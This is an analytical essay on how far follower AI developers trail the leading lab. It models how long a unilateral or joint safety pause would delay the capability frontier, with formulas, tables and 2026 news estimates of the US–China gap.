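Suppose the length of tasks that AI models can complete doubles every four months. When the leader's model can complete 16-hour tasks, the model of a follower 12 months behind can complete two-hour tasks, and that of a follower 24 months behind can complete only 15-minute tasks.

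The factor doesn't measure usefulness. Both models may be good enough for a customer whose tasks all take ten minutes and too weak for one who needs a week's work done. The factor also applies only while the trend holds, and the effect of a small error in the doubling time grows with the lag.

Percentage gaps in benchmark scores are harder still to interpret. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had shrunk to 3 per cent, from 15 per cent earlier in 2026. On the LiveBench test, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model scored 83.4. Converting that difference into months requires knowing how fast scores are rising, and that rate must slow as scores approach 100.

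### When the leader pauses

These lags matter most to people who want the leading company to pause to work on safety. Suppose the leader stops improving its models for P months, while a follower L months behind continues at the same pace without relying on the leader's work. The pause then delays the frontier (the best capability anyone has) by P or L months, whichever is shorter.

If a follower lags the leader by four months and the leader pauses for six, the frontier stands still for four months while the follower catches up. The follower then moves ahead during the last two months. The frontier has advanced by two months' progress instead of six, so the pause has delayed it by four months, and the leader now trails by two. A three-month pause would have delayed the frontier by the full three months and left the leader one month ahead.

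Slow cases therefore hardly affect the expected result of a short pause, but they matter a great deal for a long one. With the fast and slow lags from the earlier example, the average delays are:

| Share of slow cases | Six-month pause | 24-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 months | 6.0 months |
| 10% | 5.1 months | 7.8 months |
| 20% | 5.2 months | 9.6 months |

Published plans for such a pause assume that the lag will probably be short. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts plans by how much time they give for safety work. Plan A relies on strong international cooperation and allows ten years, while Plan B relies on the American government to secure one to three years. Under Plan C, a single company uses its own lead of two to nine months. A later summary of plans for that situation, *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, assumes a lead of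 one to twelve months. It recommends that the company use most of that lead for a pause but keep some, because the AI systems that take over the work will need time to proceed safely.

The relevant lag is to the nearest rival, and it can be very short. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) describes the lead passing from OpenAI to Google and then to Anthropic between autumn and spring. Anthropic was especially strong in coding, but Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* says many people soon considered OpenAI's GPT-5.5 equal to Anthropic's current Opus 4.7. If one of these companies paused, the others would limit the resulting delay long before open-weight models did. The four-month lag in Edwards and Emberson's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026) would matter only if every company with a better closed model stopped.

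### Dependent followers and joint pauses

A follower may not keep its usual pace while the leader is paused. Let r be its pace during the pause as a fraction of normal. If both companies go back to the normal pace afterwards, the delay to the frontier is:

P − max(0, rP − L)

For a six-month pause and a four-month lag, this gives:

| Follower's pace during the pause | Follower's position at the end | Delay to the frontier |
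|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 4 months behind | 6 months |
| Half | 1 month behind | 6 months |
| Normal | 2 months ahead | 4 months |
| One and a half times normal | 5 months ahead | 1 month |

A follower that relied on the leader's work would slow down if the leader did. According to the roadmap summary, if China's progress came mostly from leaked models and algorithms, slowing down early would be "basically free" for American companies. Real followers probably depend only partly on leaders, since they also spend heavily on their own experiments. They could also keep learning from the leader's existing models for some months after it stopped, so a short pause might end before they slowed down.

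But a pause could also speed followers up. Customers, investors, and engineers who wanted to work on the best models might move to a company that was still improving. If the follower's pace rose by half, a six-month pause would delay the frontier by only one month.

A joint pause delays the frontier longer than a pause by the leader alone because the nearest followers also stop. Suppose a second company is two months behind the leader and a third is seven months behind. If only the leader pauses for a year, it delays the frontier by two months. If the second company also pauses, the delay is seven months, and if all three pause, it is the full year.

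Many people in the industry accept this reasoning. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking Washington to back an international system for slowing development. Fudan University summarises a report that similarly concludes that a pause by one laboratory would achieve much less than a joint, verifiable pause by laboratories in several countries.

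The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes such an agreement on a much larger scale. In its scenario, which is a recommendation rather than a forecast, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. One commenter objected that restricting large computing clusters might not prevent someone from finding a method that needs far less computing power. The relevant follower could then be a group that nobody had counted when agreeing to the pause.

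Few real pauses exist to test the calculation. In August 2026 OpenAI paused parts of its work on the Astra model, possibly the first time a leading laboratory had publicly slowed a model's development over cyber risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Because other work continued, the pause can't show how much a full stop would delay the frontier.

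### Why advanced AI might stay easy to match

People who expect short lags can point to several ways knowledge leaves a leading company. Researchers change jobs and talk to each other, and customers can train another model on the leader's outputs. In September 2026, three American agencies, including the FBI, said that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from American models in this way, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). A follower without its own data centres can also rent computing power.

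Followers were close on several measures in 2026. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports an estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models were 4–7 months behind on cyber tasks, down from 6–10 months for most of 2025. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap between the American and Chinese frontiers at 2–3 months, down from 12–14 months, and doubts that denying China chips can preserve a lead.

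Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows that a follower can nearly catch up and then fall behind again within months. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that on 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published in July 2026, K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ranked it third in the world that month. The Korea Times reports that it had fallen to ninth by mid-September, as American companies released better models.

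Even a large gap in computing power need not produce a lag of years. Suppose that better methods and more chips together multiply every developer's effective computing power by 12 each year. A follower with a tenth of the leader's power reaches the leader's current level in:

ln(10) / ln(12) ≈ 0.93 years, or 11 months

If a rival can also narrow the gap fourfold by training on the leader's outputs, the remaining gap is 2.5-fold and the lag falls to between four and five months. On the same assumptions, a five-year lag would require a gap of about 250,000-fold. Chips alone are therefore unlikely to move language models into the slow group while growth remains this fast.

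### Why the lag might lengthen

If growth slows, the same formula gives a much longer lag for the same difference in capability. With effective computing power rising threefold a year, a tenfold gap corresponds to 25 months. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a reason to expect slower growth. Developers of leading models once needed to rent only small amounts of computing power, but they now buy tens of thousands of chips for projects that take longer to plan.

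Chips and model outputs have also become harder for Chinese companies to get. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published in late November 2026, says that the American government has tightened its rules on renting computing power in Asia to Chinese customers. Zhipu AI has reportedly postponed releases as a result. Anthropic has strengthened its defences against companies that train on its models' answers, and developers increasingly hide their models' reasoning. Tom's Hardware reports that the lag could grow from between three and six months to about nine.

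Chinese chips may not make up the difference soon. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT can do 2 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second, against 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin. China would need 25 Ascend chips to match each Rubin on that measure.

Estimates of how far China trails disagree. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that CAISI, an American government testing centre, found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models and that the gap was widening. The Decoder notes that CAISI probably has a political agenda. On the Artificial Analysis index, however, the gap had held fairly steady. By late November, the best Chinese model scored 47 on that index and the best American one 65, although Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests in ways that slightly hurt Chinese models.

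Anthropic argues that policy will decide how far China lags behind the United States. It describes one future in which the United States has a commanding lead by 2028, because it has restricted chips and stopped rivals from copying American models, and another in which China stays close behind. Anthropic would benefit commercially from those restrictions, so its forecast deserves some caution, but the reported delays at Zhipu AI suggest that restrictions can slow rivals.

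None of these estimates puts language models among the slow cases. Even nine months is less than half the time Baidu took to follow Waymo's public opening. But if the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every four months, a nine-month lead means the leader can handle tasks nearly five times as long as its rivals can.

AI-assisted research could change the lag more than any chip rule. Epoch AI points out that leading companies can run more copies of the best models to speed up their research. In April 2026 it judged the gains perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. Followers would gain too, and The Decoder reports that Chinese developers say their models already speed up their work. But a company with better models and more chips could gain more, so the gap could widen even if nobody's share of the chips changed.

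A lag could stay short in months but matter far more if AI systems sped up research. If they cut the doubling time for task length from four months to two, a follower six months behind would go from handling tasks about a third as long as the leader's to tasks an eighth as long. If the leader paused and the follower kept pace, the frontier would still be delayed by at most six months, but each month of delay would mean forgoing much more progress.

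Leaders may also keep their best models private. Published lags would then understate how far behind followers are, and followers could not train on those models' outputs.
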